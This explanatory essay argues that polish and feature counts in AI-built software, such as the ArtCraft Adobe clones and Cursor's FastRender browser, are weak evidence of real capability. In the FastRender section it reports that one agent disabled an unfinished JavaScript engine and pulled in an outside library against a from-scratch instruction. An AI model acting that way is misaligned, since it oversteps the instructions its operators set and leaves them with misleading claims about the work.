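# Why polished AI-built prototypes mislead judgments of real capability

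## Why a finished look used to be good evidence

A prototype is an early version of a product, built to test an idea or show it to someone. A software prototype can be a few drawn screens or a running program, and it usually leaves things out on purpose. A prototype of an online shop may take no real payments, because its maker only wants to learn whether customers can find the checkout. AI systems can now turn a short description into a running program with a tidy interface and many features within hours, and they write documents and research papers that look just as complete.

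The software is built by coding agents, which are AI models that read and edit files, run commands and work through many steps on their own. An agent writes some code, starts the program, reads the error message, changes the code and tries again. The result tends to have a lot of surface polish, meaning qualities visible at a glance, such as layout, fluency, number of features and apparent completeness. People judge the program by its polish and then judge the AI system by the program. Both judgments can go wrong because demo-grade and production-grade software look alike. Demo-grade software works when someone, usually its maker, shows it on chosen inputs, usually once. To be production-grade, software has to keep working for real users, on inputs nobody foresaw, under attack and after later changes.

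### A booking app, shown for five minutes

Suppose a hairdresser wants an app for appointments, and a coding agent builds one. In the demonstration, the maker opens the calendar, picks Saturday at ten, types a name, presses "Book" and gets a confirmation. Programmers call this the happy path, the sequence of steps and inputs they mainly designed the program for. An edge case is an unusual but possible input or situation that the program must also handle, and a booking app has many.

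Two customers may try to book Saturday at ten. The program checks whether the slot is free, then records the booking a few milliseconds later. If it checks for both customers before recording either booking, both get a confirmation and both turn up. The usual fix is to have the database check and record in one indivisible step. The fault won't appear in a demonstration with only one customer.

A program also has to handle unexpected input, such as the date 31 February, an empty name, or a phone number with a stray space. An attacker might put part of a database command into the name field, and a carelessly written program would execute it.

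Connections fail too. A customer on a train presses "Book", the request reaches the salon's server, and the phone loses its signal before the confirmation comes back. The customer sees an error and presses again. Unless the server recognises the second request as a repeat, the salon now has two bookings and perhaps two payments.

Access rights are harder to see. Suppose each booking has a web address that ends in its number, such as 1041, and a customer changes this to 1042. If the server checks only that the visitor has logged in, not that the booking is theirs, the page shows a stranger's name and phone number. A maker who demonstrates the app from a single account sees the same pages a secure app would show.

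Months later the salon hires a second hairdresser, so two customers should now be able to book the same hour. Whoever changes the program has to find every part written for one customer per hour: the calendar, the reminders, and the cancellations. If they miss the cancellations, one customer's cancellation may also delete the other's appointment. When a change breaks something that worked before, programmers call it a regression.

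Developers guard against all this with automatic tests, small programs that run the app and compare what it does with what it should do. Researchers who evaluate coding agents often keep some of these tests hidden from the agent while it works, so it cannot fit its code to them.

In a five-minute demonstration, an app with all of these faults could look identical to one with none. If the maker wanted to know whether customers understand the calendar, the demonstration may still have been a good way to find out.

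### What polish was worth

Judging software by its looks used to be at least partly reasonable, because human teams usually added polish late and at some expense. A team whose app double-booked customers had good reason to fix that before paying a designer for icons and animations, and a team that ran out of money or skill often never got to the icons. Polished programs therefore came disproportionately from teams whose software already worked well in other respects.

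Even then, the inference had a well-known weakness. Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former consultant, described it in *The Iceberg Secret, Revealed* (2002), on his site Joel on Software. He estimated that the user interface takes about 10% of the programming work, or 5% if bug fixing is included, and that the visible pixels take less than 1%. Clients who don't program don't know this. Spolsky once showed a client's executives a web project whose code was almost complete but which still had plain fonts and no graphic design. They spent the whole meeting complaining about the appearance, which took roughly a day to fix. He also warned that nonprogrammers who see a beautiful screen will think the program is almost done. He advised making unfinished parts look unfinished, for instance by using scrawls for icons until the functions behind them exist.

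Spolsky's figures are slightly at odds with the idea that polish took a lot of work. If the pixels were 1% of the work, anyone could fake them, and people did, with Photoshop mock-ups. A picture of an interface was therefore never much evidence. A polished program that ran, with dozens of buttons that did something, was much harder to produce without competent people and a good deal of time. Coding agents have made that easy too. They can produce a tidy interface and a working happy path on the first afternoon, before anyone has thought about what happens when two customers want the same slot.

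Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the loss. Call a program sound if it would hold up in production. Then, reading the vertical bar as "given that it is":

P(sound | polished) = P(polished | sound) × P(sound) ÷ P(polished)

All the numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody measured them. Let the chance that a program is sound, before anyone looks at it, be 0.3. Among human-made programs, let polish appear in 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Among AI-made programs, let it appear in 95% and 85%. Out of 1,000 programs of each kind:

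| | Human-made | AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and polished | 270 | 285 |
| Unsound but polished | 140 | 595 |
| All polished programs | 410 | 880 |
| Chance that a polished program is sound | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Polish raises the chance that a human-made program is sound from 0.3 to about 0.66, but it raises the chance for an AI-made program only to about 0.32. This is because polish is 4.5 times as common in sound human-made programs as in unsound ones (0.90 ÷ 0.20), but only about 1.1 times as common in sound AI-made programs as in unsound ones (0.95 ÷ 0.85). A client who learned to judge software from human-made programs and applies the same ratio to an AI-made one will put the chance of soundness at about 0.66 when it is about 0.32.

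This doesn't make polish a bad sign, and it doesn't make AI-made programs worse, since the example gives both kinds the same starting chance of being sound. If coding agents improved until 60% of their programs were sound, a polished one would have about a 0.63 chance of being sound, nearly all of it due to the better agents rather than the polish. To learn more about one particular program, the client needs evidence that is much more common in sound programs than in unsound ones. Suppose 95% of sound programs but only 10% of unsound ones can handle two people trying to book the same slot at the same instant. Passing that check would raise the chance that the program is sound from 0.3 to 0.80.

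### What looks do to other judgments

Bayes' rule describes what a careful judge should conclude, but people let a general impression affect their judgments of particular qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. In the classic experiment, reported in *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 University of Michigan students a seven-minute videotaped interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half the students saw him answer questions warmly, and the other half saw him answer coldly, with open distrust of his students. As planned, students liked him more in the warm version, rating him 5.48 on an eight-point scale, against 3.18 in the cold one.

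The man's looks and accent were the same in both versions, but students rated them differently. Most who saw the warm version found his physical appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. His accent split the warm group about evenly and irritated the great majority of the cold group. To check that he had not smiled more in one version, Nisbett and Wilson showed both tapes without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his looks and mannerisms barely differed. Most students denied that how much they liked him had affected their ratings. Those who saw the cold version reversed cause and effect, believing that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

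*When You're Hot, You're Hot!* describes a related experiment in which people who believed a lecturer was warm, because the researchers had told them so, saw him as a more effective teacher than people who believed he was cold. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo, in which people guess at qualities they know little about, from a strong one, in which they misjudge qualities they can plainly see. The weak kind is enough to mislead someone watching a software demonstration. The screen shows nothing about access rights, so the viewer guesses at them from the rest of the program.

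In an early study of interfaces, *Apparent Usability vs. Inherent Usability*, Kurosu and Kashimura (1995) had 26 people, most of them designers and engineers, arrange the same cash machine keys and displays on a screen. Then 252 students rated the 26 layouts for beauty and for how easy they looked to use. The two ratings correlated at 0.589, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Designers believed that seven features would make a machine easier to use. Six of these correlated only weakly or moderately with apparent ease (−0.31 to 0.14). The seventh, a familiar arrangement of the number keys, correlated at 0.73, so the students paid some attention to function. But they only looked at the layouts and never used them.

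Tractinsky (1997), in *Aesthetics and Apparent Usability*, expected the link between beauty and perceived ease of use to be weaker in Israel than in Japan, suspecting that Israelis care less about beauty. Among 104 engineering students, the correlation was 0.921. It stayed very high in two further experiments, with 81 and 108 students. In those, students rated beauty and ease of use in separate rounds, so that one rating was less likely to influence the other.

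Using a product may not correct an impression formed from its looks. Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000), in *What is beautiful is usable*, tested this with 132 engineering students and a simulated cash machine. Each student worked through eleven tasks on a layout they had rated high, middling or low for beauty. For about half the students, the researchers made the machine harder to use: it paused for an average of nine extra seconds per task, some buttons did not respond to the first press, and one task blocked a shortcut. Tasks took 37.5 seconds on this machine and 23.5 seconds on the normal one. Yet the students' usability ratings afterwards followed the beauty of the layout, and the added faults had no statistically significant effect on them.

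This result is startling, but probably not one to rely on too heavily. The session was short, a single question measured usability, and each student used only one version, so had no faster machine for comparison. Later experiments have produced conflicting results. Sonderegger and Sauer (2010) gave 60 adolescents one of two simulated mobile phones with identical functions, and those with the attractive phone rated it more usable. Perrig, Ueffing and colleagues (2023), in *Smartphone app aesthetics influence users' experience and performance*, found the same with 281 people and two versions of a web app.

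However, for *Is beautiful really usable?*, Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012) built four versions of an online shop that varied looks and usability separately. Among their 80 participants, looks did not change perceived usability. Instead, people who had struggled with a hard-to-use shop found it uglier afterwards. In *Is beautiful usable?*, Bargas-Avila (2012) attributes this to frustration and the bad mood that follows.

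A longer experiment, *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability*, had 117 people each use one of four versions of a medical practice's website on four successive days. Again, the site's looks had no significant effect on usability ratings, but its actual usability did. The ratings rose over the four days even though people completed no more of their tasks correctly.

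The size of the effect is uncertain. In *The Inference of Perceived Usability From Beauty*, Hassenzahl and Monk (2010) reviewed 25 correlations from 15 papers and found that they varied remarkably. They attributed this to inconsistent methods, including the unsystematic choice of products. Looks also carry some information about ease of use. The University of Wuppertal's *Aesthetics as a performance booster* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 31 studies with 18,794 participants, which found that attractive interfaces slightly to moderately improve how well people actually perform.

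*Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability* (Thielsch, Engel and Hirschfeld, 2015) is the most useful of these experiments for judging demonstrations, because it compares people's ratings of websites before and after using them. In the experiment, 57 students saw screenshots of ten websites for at most ten seconds each and rated how usable each site was. They then had to find a piece of information on each live site and rated its usability again. The ratings from screenshots correlated at 0.84 with how attractive the sites were and at −0.07 with how often people completed the task. The ratings after use correlated at 0.05 with attractiveness and at 0.62 with task completion. Ten websites is a small sample, but the contrast is large.

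A few minutes of real use seem to correct much of what people misjudge at a glance about ease of use. But they don't reveal the hairdresser's double booking, because one person trying the app alone will never run into it, however long they use it.

### Two questions in one demonstration

An AI system's best-case performance is what it achieves on its best attempt or under favourable conditions. Its consistent performance is what it achieves every time, across repeated attempts and small variations of the task. People who watch a demonstration of a program the system built tend to confuse the two, because they see one success and expect the next attempt to succeed too.

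One real success is excellent evidence that a coding agent can do a task at all. If the app takes a booking and stores it, then a coding agent can build such an app, however many later attempts fail. But one success is weak evidence that the agent can do the task dependably. An agent that succeeds 99 times in 100 is only about twice as likely to succeed on its first try as one that succeeds half the time. The evidence is weaker still if the maker ran the agent many times and showed the best result, because an agent that mostly fails could have produced it.

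It is also easy to confuse how dependably an agent builds good apps with how dependably a finished app takes bookings. A researcher who only wants to know whether machines can write booking software at all needs neither kind of dependability, while a company that plans to give an agent such work every week needs both. The hairdresser has only one app and needs it to work every Saturday.

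## The AI-built copies of Adobe and Microsoft programs, October 2026

Early in October 2026 Brandon Thomas, a software engineer in Atlanta, gave away AI-built copies of seven programs by Adobe, whose software has been the standard in design for decades. According to May (2026), in *AI cloned Adobe's apps for free in design's Napster moment*, Adobe had upset him by charging a fee for cancelling a subscription early. He had Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, write the copies in the programming language Rust, and he released them under the name ArtCraft as open source, so anyone may use, read and change the code.

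On 3 October, Thomas announced the programs on X as "replacements" for Adobe's. *ArtCraft review* (Popular AI, 2026) lists each program with its Adobe counterpart: PhotoCraft for Photoshop (images), LightCraft for Lightroom (photo collections), VectorCraft for Illustrator (drawings), FilmCraft for Premiere Pro (video), EffectCraft for After Effects (motion graphics), DesignCraft for InDesign (page layout) and PdfCraft for Acrobat Pro (PDF documents).

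Thomas also promoted the copies on Reddit, where he said he planned to reach 100% parity within a month, meaning they would do everything the originals do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude*. Commenters warned about the safety of the downloads and doubted that everything worked. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, Thomas wrote, "I just one-shotted Photoshop. The whole thing," meaning that he had built it in a single attempt. He probably didn't mean this literally, since *ArtCraft* (2026), from the Photoshop teaching site PHLEARN, says the work took two weeks.

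After the Reddit posts, Thomas told Hacker News that the project was "not anywhere close to ready", according to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026). In fairness to him, the programs had carried a warning almost from the start. Three days after the announcement, Nicolas (2026) described PhotoCraft in *ArtCraft* as an early alpha, a version that developers release for testing long before it is finished.

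Some of the press was less careful. May judged from the screenshots that the programs were "as close to the real thing as you can imagine". On 8 October the design site Creative Bloq ran John (2026), *Someone just rebuilt Adobe Creative Cloud with AI*. Five days later it published a hands-on test, *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones*, whose headline also mentioned "some big problems".

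Screenshots were an especially poor guide to these programs' capability because the programs are copies. Adobe's designers spent decades deciding where the panels go and what the menus contain, so a program that reproduces their layout looks mature from its first day, and that look is mostly evidence of Adobe's work. The menus also give a coding agent a ready-made list of commands to implement, which makes it easy to reach a high feature count.

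### Counting features and counting work

PhotoCraft's documents at first emphasised how many of Photoshop's features it had. After people began using the program heavily, the developers added a separate estimate of its readiness for real work. Popular AI found that PhotoCraft had a large part of Photoshop's visible features, but the developers put its readiness at only about 45%.

The same gap appeared in the copies of Microsoft programs that Thomas released within days of the Adobe ones. The figures below come from the project, as TechSpot's *The developer who cloned Photoshop using AI* (2026) reported them on 13 October.

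| Program | Counterpart of | Commands or features present | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridCraft | Excel | 89% of ribbon and menu commands | about 50% ready for real work |
| DeckCraft | PowerPoint | 79% of 191 features | about 55% ready for real work |
| WordCraft | Word | 88% of ribbon commands | about 60% feature parity |

GridCraft has a higher feature count than DeckCraft but is less ready for use, so if the project's own estimates are right, the count ranks the two programs in the wrong order. WordCraft's two figures both measure features but differ by 28 points, which suggests how much the result depends on what the developer counts as a feature.

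Part of the gap arises because a job can need several commands. Suppose a spreadsheet job needs six different commands, and each has an 89% chance of being present, independently of the others. The chance that all six are present is 0.89⁶, or about 50%. The match with GridCraft's readiness is probably a coincidence. The true chance should be higher, because real jobs mostly use common commands, which a developer is likely to add first. But any commands that are present and don't work would reduce the chance of completing the job.

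That second assumption is the weaker one, as a line of text in a Photoshop file shows. The file stores the line both as text, with its font, size and spacing, and as a picture of the finished line. A designer might open a poster in an AI-built copy of Photoshop and change "Sale" to "Summer sale".

The copy now has to arrange the letters itself. If it spaces them slightly differently from Photoshop, the longer line may no longer fit and a word may drop to the next row, so the copy's version of the command gives a different result.

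Or the line may be fine until the designer saves the poster. If the copy writes only the picture to the file, it loses the text data without showing an error. The poster looks perfect when the designer opens it again, but nobody can edit the words.

In a third, worse version, the copy saves the new picture but leaves the old text beside it. A colleague opens the poster in Photoshop, sees "Summer sale" and clicks on it to edit it. Photoshop then redraws the line from the stored text, so it reads "Sale" again. The file seemed to save correctly, and the fault appears only in another program, perhaps weeks later and at the client's office.

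The poster is invented, but Popular AI describes the same kinds of failures: features that behave differently, files that the program displays without keeping everything needed to edit them, and exports that finish but fail in the next program. Someone using a checklist would still tick "edit text" in every case.

The 45% figure also deserves some suspicion, because it is the developers' estimate of their own program and nobody has defined a unit of readiness. Popular AI's testers found that the project's readiness figures broadly agreed with their own experience of which programs were stronger, but they treated the figures as a warning about the risk of switching, not as benchmark scores. Readiness also depends on what the user needs, so a program that is unusable for someone whose work requires one missing function may be fully ready for someone who crops holiday photos.

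InfoQ also reported the roadmap's estimate that full parity would take another 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours, where an agent-hour is one coding agent working for one hour. A month has about 720 hours, so three to six agents running day and night could do the work in a month. By that estimate, the original promise wasn't absurd, at least for PhotoCraft alone. But the estimate could only include work the developers knew about. The readiness score had just fallen because users found problems that the feature count had missed, and there was no reason to think they had found them all.

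### 134 files out of 135

At version 0.5.0, the project page for ArtCraft's *PhotoCraft* advertised that the program opens and saves layered Photoshop documents. The most impressive number on the page was that "134 of 135 real-world test files round-trip byte for byte". In a round trip, a program opens a file and saves it again, and the tester compares the new file with the old one. Byte for byte means that the two files are identical.

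This is useful because Photoshop files contain many kinds of data, and a poorly written program drops whatever it can't handle. Judging by these results, someone who opens a client's poster in PhotoCraft, looks at it and saves it out of habit would very rarely damage the file.

But a program can pass the test without being able to interpret most of the file. It only has to keep the original bytes of each part it doesn't handle and write them back in the same place, so a program that only copies files would score 135 out of 135. Preserving the unhandled parts is a sensible way to build an editor, and Thomas's agents may well have done it.

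The test also doesn't cover editing. In the poster example, a program passes if it opens the file and saves it with the text and its picture unchanged. Any of the three faults could still appear as soon as the designer changes a word. After an edit, the new file should differ from the old one, so comparing them byte for byte wouldn't show whether the changes are correct or harmful. A more demanding test would be to make one edit in PhotoCraft, save the file, open it in Photoshop, and check that the edit is there, that it is still editable, and that nothing else has changed.

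How well the result applies to other people's files depends on where the 135 files came from. If they were a random sample of the files designers use, one failure in 135 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4% (95% confidence interval). If the agents used the same files while writing the code, the result is weaker evidence, because they could have tailored the program to those files.

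The reviewers' experience fits this reading. Popular AI named the exchange of layered files with Photoshop as PhotoCraft's biggest professional weakness, especially when the files contain complicated Adobe-specific structures. This is consistent with the result for the 134 files, because a program can return an unedited file unharmed and still be unreliable when the user edits it.

### What the testers found

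PhotoCraft got the most attention. Ernie Smith wrote in Tedium's *What ArtCraft’s Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026) that he was editing an image within a couple of minutes and found the programs fast and small. Deeper in the interface, the colour pickers and secondary menus were rough. Popular AI's testers confirmed that layers, masks and filters worked and judged PhotoCraft useful for basic and moderate image editing.

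A blogger who has used Photoshop semi-professionally for nearly thirty years tried PhotoCraft 0.7.0 for McHenry's Lair's *ArtCraft Review* (2026). The blogger found it surprisingly familiar but still a long way from the current Photoshop, with functions closer to those of the 2020 version. Though meant as a reservation, this is also quite a compliment to a program that was a few weeks old. The comparison is only an impression, because the blogger had not gone through every tool.

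VectorCraft did best in Popular AI's test. It could already handle ordinary drawing jobs if the user was willing to save in open formats such as SVG and PDF. That condition probably explains some of its success, because a designer who starts a drawing in VectorCraft and exports it as a PDF never has to exchange an editable file with Illustrator. PdfCraft also managed useful everyday tasks.

DesignCraft and EffectCraft did worse. Popular AI named them as the programs whose feature counts mislead most, because both offer many of the familiar commands but failed at central parts of professional work in real use. Smith found smaller faults in DesignCraft. It didn't detect the computer's fonts until Smith installed an update released minutes earlier, and it offered no way to set a colour by its hex code, the six-character code that specifies an exact shade. PhotoCraft, which the same developer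 built with the same AI model and released at the same time, did offer this option.

FilmCraft is the least documented of the programs. Popular AI found working timelines, the strips on which an editor arranges clips, but Joe Foley concluded in Creative Bloq's test that the suite wasn't ready to replace Photoshop or Premiere. He also noted that Thomas didn't claim it could yet replace existing software.

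Popular AI's testers found that simple tasks often went surprisingly well across the suite, while demanding ones exposed bugs, delays and missing behaviour. Their verdict on whether the programs could replace Adobe's was "not yet for most professional users". They advised readers to test the programs on copies of their own projects before cancelling a subscription.

These tests were not controlled comparisons. The testers chose their own tasks, several spent only a short time with each program, and a reviewer testing whether a free program can replace Photoshop will look for places where it can't. Still, their findings broadly agree, and they are much better evidence than screenshots.

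### How much the copies do show

Every tester who reported in detail got some real work out of ArtCraft, so it would be wrong to call it a fake. Popular AI called it "much more than a visual clone". The programs are free and need no account. They run on Linux, which Adobe's main programs don't, and Foley put them at around 50 megabytes each, compared with several gigabytes for the originals. PhotoCraft doesn't have to equal Photoshop to be useful to a Linux user who wants to touch up photos.

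Development is also impressively fast. PhotoCraft's page offered version 0.5.0 early in October, the McHenry's Lair review of 12 October used 0.7.0, and by the next day Popular AI found 0.8.2. Several of the other programs had new releases on 12 October. A fault described in a review might be gone two days later, so Popular AI warned that its own verdict could soon be out of date.

Claude Opus 5.5 can write a working image editor with layers and masks, and working code in half a dozen other fields, in weeks. Before 2026 a single developer would have needed years for this, if they finished at all. But Thomas is an experienced engineer who directed the work, so the result is much better evidence of what such a person can do with coding agents than of what the agents would have done for the hairdresser. It also shows how fast the agents got to a program that is about half ready, by the developers'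 own estimate, but not how long the other half will take, because the first half contained most of the things that were easy to list.

By November, coverage mostly left out such details. On 1 November, about when the promised month ran out, Engadget published Dent (2026), *AI Software Clones Are Coming For Big-Name Companies Like Adobe*, with a summary that said the clones were "shaking things up". In mid-November, gen-ai.news' *AI Ambition* (2026) described Thomas as ArtCraft's chief executive, with plans to rebuild much more of the internet's basic software. He now called the Photoshop copy a proof of concept, which is fair and much more modest than "the whole thing". The article went further and called PhotoCraft a usable alternative to software that had never had a serious free competitor. Foley had already named one in the test, Affinity, a free program that can do most of what people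 do in Photoshop and Illustrator.

Thomas's talk about the project kept the bolder wording in its title, *How I cloned Adobe with AI*. On 19 November, the blogger Else (2026) recommended the talk in a post of the same name and thought Thomas might be right that AI could repair what had gone wrong with the web.

The best indication of how well LightCraft worked at the start of December is a test from 30 November, described in Brennan (2026), *Testing LightCraft*. Brennan, a fairly experienced Lightroom user, processed photos from a Sony camera on a Mac, from import to export. At first LightCraft would not import photos from a folder, one of the first things people do with such a program. This worked after an update and a restart. Brennan could then adjust exposure and colour much as in Lightroom, copy the edits to other photos and export the results quickly. Brennan was also pleasantly surprised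 by the option to add tags during import.

The remaining complaints were small. The arrow keys didn't move the sliders, some keyboard shortcuts differed, and LightCraft couldn't show a photo's exposure settings over the image. Brennan made another complaint because he had missed a setting, so reviewers can also underrate a program when they test it only briefly. Brennan called LightCraft a promising competitor to Lightroom.

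Eight weeks after the announcement, LightCraft could do a photographer's ordinary work but had not reached 100% parity. PhotoCraft is harder to judge because Brennan's job ended with exported images, which almost any program can open, whereas PhotoCraft's main weakness in October was handing editable files back to Photoshop.

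## A web browser and a C compiler written by teams of agents

The most talked-about AI-built program of January 2026 was FastRender, a web browser that a swarm of agents had written in about a week, according to the coding-tool company Cursor. The first outsiders who tried to build it got only error messages, so it was harder to judge than ArtCraft, which anyone could download in October 2026 and inspect for faults. In February 2026 Anthropic followed with a C compiler written by a smaller team of agents, and its claims about the compiler were much easier to check.

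### What a browser has to do

A web page arrives as text in several languages. The HTML contains the words and marks which are headings, links and so on. The CSS sets fonts, colours and column widths. The browser reads both and works out which CSS rules apply to each element, even when rules conflict. Then it calculates where everything goes on the screen and draws it. Most pages also contain JavaScript programs, which can change anything on the page after it has loaded.

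The part of a browser that does this is its engine. Writing an engine takes so much work that nearly all browsers use one of three: Blink in Chrome and Edge, WebKit in Safari, and Gecko in Firefox.

A browser can look good in a demonstration even when it has faults. If its engine misreads a CSS rule, a button may be the wrong colour, but the page stays readable and a viewer may not notice. A screenshot also doesn't show whether JavaScript works, how long the page took to load, or how the browser would handle a malicious page.

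### Planners, workers and a judge

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer behind FastRender, described how hard it was to get many agents to work on one program. At first, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, each had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

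Cursor then gave the agents different jobs. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas of the code. Workers each took one task and finished it without consulting other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Cursor's engineers later dropped the judge because they found the agents were reasonably good at finishing what they had started.

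Lin told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) shows one machine's status screen, with nine planners working on the browser's handling of CSS, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished.

FastRender is written in Rust, a language that a compiler has to translate before a computer can run it. If the compiler finds an error, there is no program to run. Most teams try to make sure the program still compiles after each commit, which is a saved set of changes. Cursor tried this too, but *Towards self-driving codebases* explains that a single typo could then halt the whole swarm, with many agents rushing to fix it and getting in each other's way. So Cursor let the agents commit code with small errors and relied on other agents to repair them soon afterwards. Lin reported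 that the error rate stayed small and steady, though the code was perhaps "rarely completely clean", and concluded that such a system needs a separate, repaired copy for release. The code that was public when Cursor announced the browser was not such a copy.

### The announcement, and the first attempts to build it

In his post of 14 January, Lin wrote that the project had over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. He included a link to the code and a short screen recording, but did not explain how to run the browser. Below the recording he added that "building a browser from scratch is extremely difficult".

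Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, made bigger claims on X. The Hacker News user nindalf quoted him as saying the browser had more than three million lines of code, a "from-scratch" engine and "a custom JS VM" (its own system for running JavaScript). Truell also wrote that the browser "kind of works". His post got over 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

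Two days after the announcement, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes published the results of trying to compile FastRender. The compiler stopped with 34 errors and 94 warnings. The project's automatic checks had also been failing, and Cursor had accepted recent changes anyway. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reported finding no commit among the latest 100 that compiled cleanly.

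The post accused Cursor of giving the impression that its prototype worked while leaving out what anyone would need to check it. It conceded that Cursor had never explicitly said the browser worked, so nobody could call the announcement a lie. As a low bar, it proposed that a browser should compile and display a trivial HTML file.

The criticism of the evidence was right. But embedding-shapes also suspected that FastRender had never been able to compile, and 100 commits out of nearly 30,000 is a small sample for that conclusion. Lin put the swarm's peak rate at about 1,000 commits an hour, so if the last hundred came near that pace, they covered about six minutes of work. If the screen recording was genuine, some version must have produced it, but Cursor had not identified which.

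Cursor then released a version that fixed the build problems. On 19 January Willison followed the new instructions on a Mac and got a browser window. He loaded Google's home page, which looked mostly right, although the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. His own blog was legible, but a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once.

This shows that the agents had written a browser that could display pages their maker hadn't picked. It doesn't quite settle what state the code was in on the 14th, because Lin later described a swarm getting a heavily broken codebase working again in a few days.

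Earlier that month, Willison had predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. In a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) thought he might have been off by three years and was "very surprised to see something this capable emerge so quickly". He didn't expect such projects to compete with Chrome any time soon. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Goldman that he wouldn't replace Chrome with FastRender.

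Willison and embedding-shapes disagree less than their tone suggests. Willison wanted to know whether agents could write something like a browser at all, and one working build was enough to answer that. But embedding-shapes wanted to know whether Cursor had shown that they could, and on 16 January it hadn't. A reader who believed the announcement on 14 January turned out to be roughly right about what the agents could do, but had very little evidence for it at the time.

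### How much of it was new

In the interview, Lin and Willison opened Wikipedia, CNN and FastRender's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. All three were usable, if a little slow. They chose pages that work without JavaScript because FastRender's JavaScript engine wasn't working yet. One agent had used a setting in the code to switch the engine off while other agents were still writing it.

So the "custom JS VM" in Truell's post existed, and its lines counted towards the total, but a user couldn't run a script with it. ArtCraft's feature counts had a similar weakness, since a command could be in the menu without working.

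The words "from scratch" caused a separate argument. nindalf checked the project's list of outside libraries and found html5ever and cssparser, which read HTML and CSS, and rquickjs, which lets Rust programs use QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. The first two come from Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla began years earlier. nindalf concluded that FastRender was just a more roundabout version of Servo.

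That goes too far, because reading HTML and CSS is only the start of the job, and the agents had written much of the code that lays out and draws the page. Willison took faults such as a giant plus sign next to Google's search button as evidence of this, since a program that merely wrapped an existing engine wouldn't have them. But the agents had copied in and modified a library called Taffy to handle flexbox and grid, two common ways of laying out a page. They also used Skia for drawing and HarfBuzz for shaping text, which few people would hold against them because established browsers do the same.

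Lin agreed that the agents should have written some of these parts themselves. An agent had apparently brought in QuickJS as a stopgap because it needed a JavaScript engine before the other agents had finished theirs. Lin blamed the instructions, which asked for a browser from scratch but didn't specify which libraries the agents could use. Cursor fixed the problem in a later run by naming the forbidden libraries. This fairly explains how it happened, but Truell had already told millions of people that the engine was from scratch.

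### Twenty thousand lines

Annoyed by the attention FastRender got, embedding-shapes built a rival in three days, working alone and directing one coding agent. The rival had about 20,000 lines of Rust and used no outside Rust libraries, only the image and text functions that come with Windows, macOS and Linux.

In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) opened his blog in a browser built by one person and one agent. It rendered the layout, colour gradients and a small vector icon correctly but left out one picture. He found the code pretty readable. By then FastRender had reached about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many as the smaller browser, but the two rendered his blog about equally well.

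One blog is a weak basis for comparing browsers, and FastRender was meant to support far more web standards. But Willison had assumed that a browser would take millions of lines of code and an elaborate system of parallel agents, and he changed his mind. He told the Hacker News user Imustaskforhelp that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms of agents are worthwhile.

Lines of code were never a good measure of a program, but they indicated how much effort a human team had put in, because somebody had to write each one. Agents write code with almost no human effort, and they often write the same thing twice. Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic found duplication so common in AI-written code that he gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. The instructions given to FastRender's agents probably added to its size too. Lin found that when he told agents to implement the web's specifications,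 they worked in depth on features that pages rarely use.

Even the number of lines was uncertain. Lin gave over one million, Truell over three million and Willison 1.6 million, all within two weeks. They may have counted at different times or included different files.

The code-quality company Software Improvement Group ran FastRender through its analysis software in February. *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) put the codebase at about 110 person-years of work. That figure makes the swarm's week look astonishing, but it measures only the amount of code, which the company divided by the average output of Rust programmers. For three million lines, this implies an output of about 27,000 lines per person per year. At that rate, the 20,000-line browser represents about nine months of one programmer's work, and every duplicated function in FastRender raises the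 estimate for FastRender.

The company's other results are more informative about the code. FastRender scored 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the company sees, and 2.1 for architecture. A typical change would take about four times as long as in a four-star codebase. Software Improvement Group sells this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in finding problems. It also didn't test how well the browser displayed pages. Still, its scores fit Lin's account that the first version had settled on a structure that couldn't grow into a full browser.

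Cursor wanted to find out whether a swarm could work for a week with nobody steering, and its experiment answered that question. The small browser didn't test this, because a talented engineer steered its agent for three days. The small browser does make it harder to say that Cursor's browser needed a swarm.

By November a single agent could do this kind of work with much less supervision. *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) describes seven weeks in which Claude wrote a browser called SWB, with Opus 5.5 doing the hardest parts. Rašić, a software developer, specified which websites should work and made almost no other decisions. The one important exception was telling Claude to work on one thing at a time, after several agents kept editing the same files in the first days and the project nearly collapsed. It has gone smoothly since.

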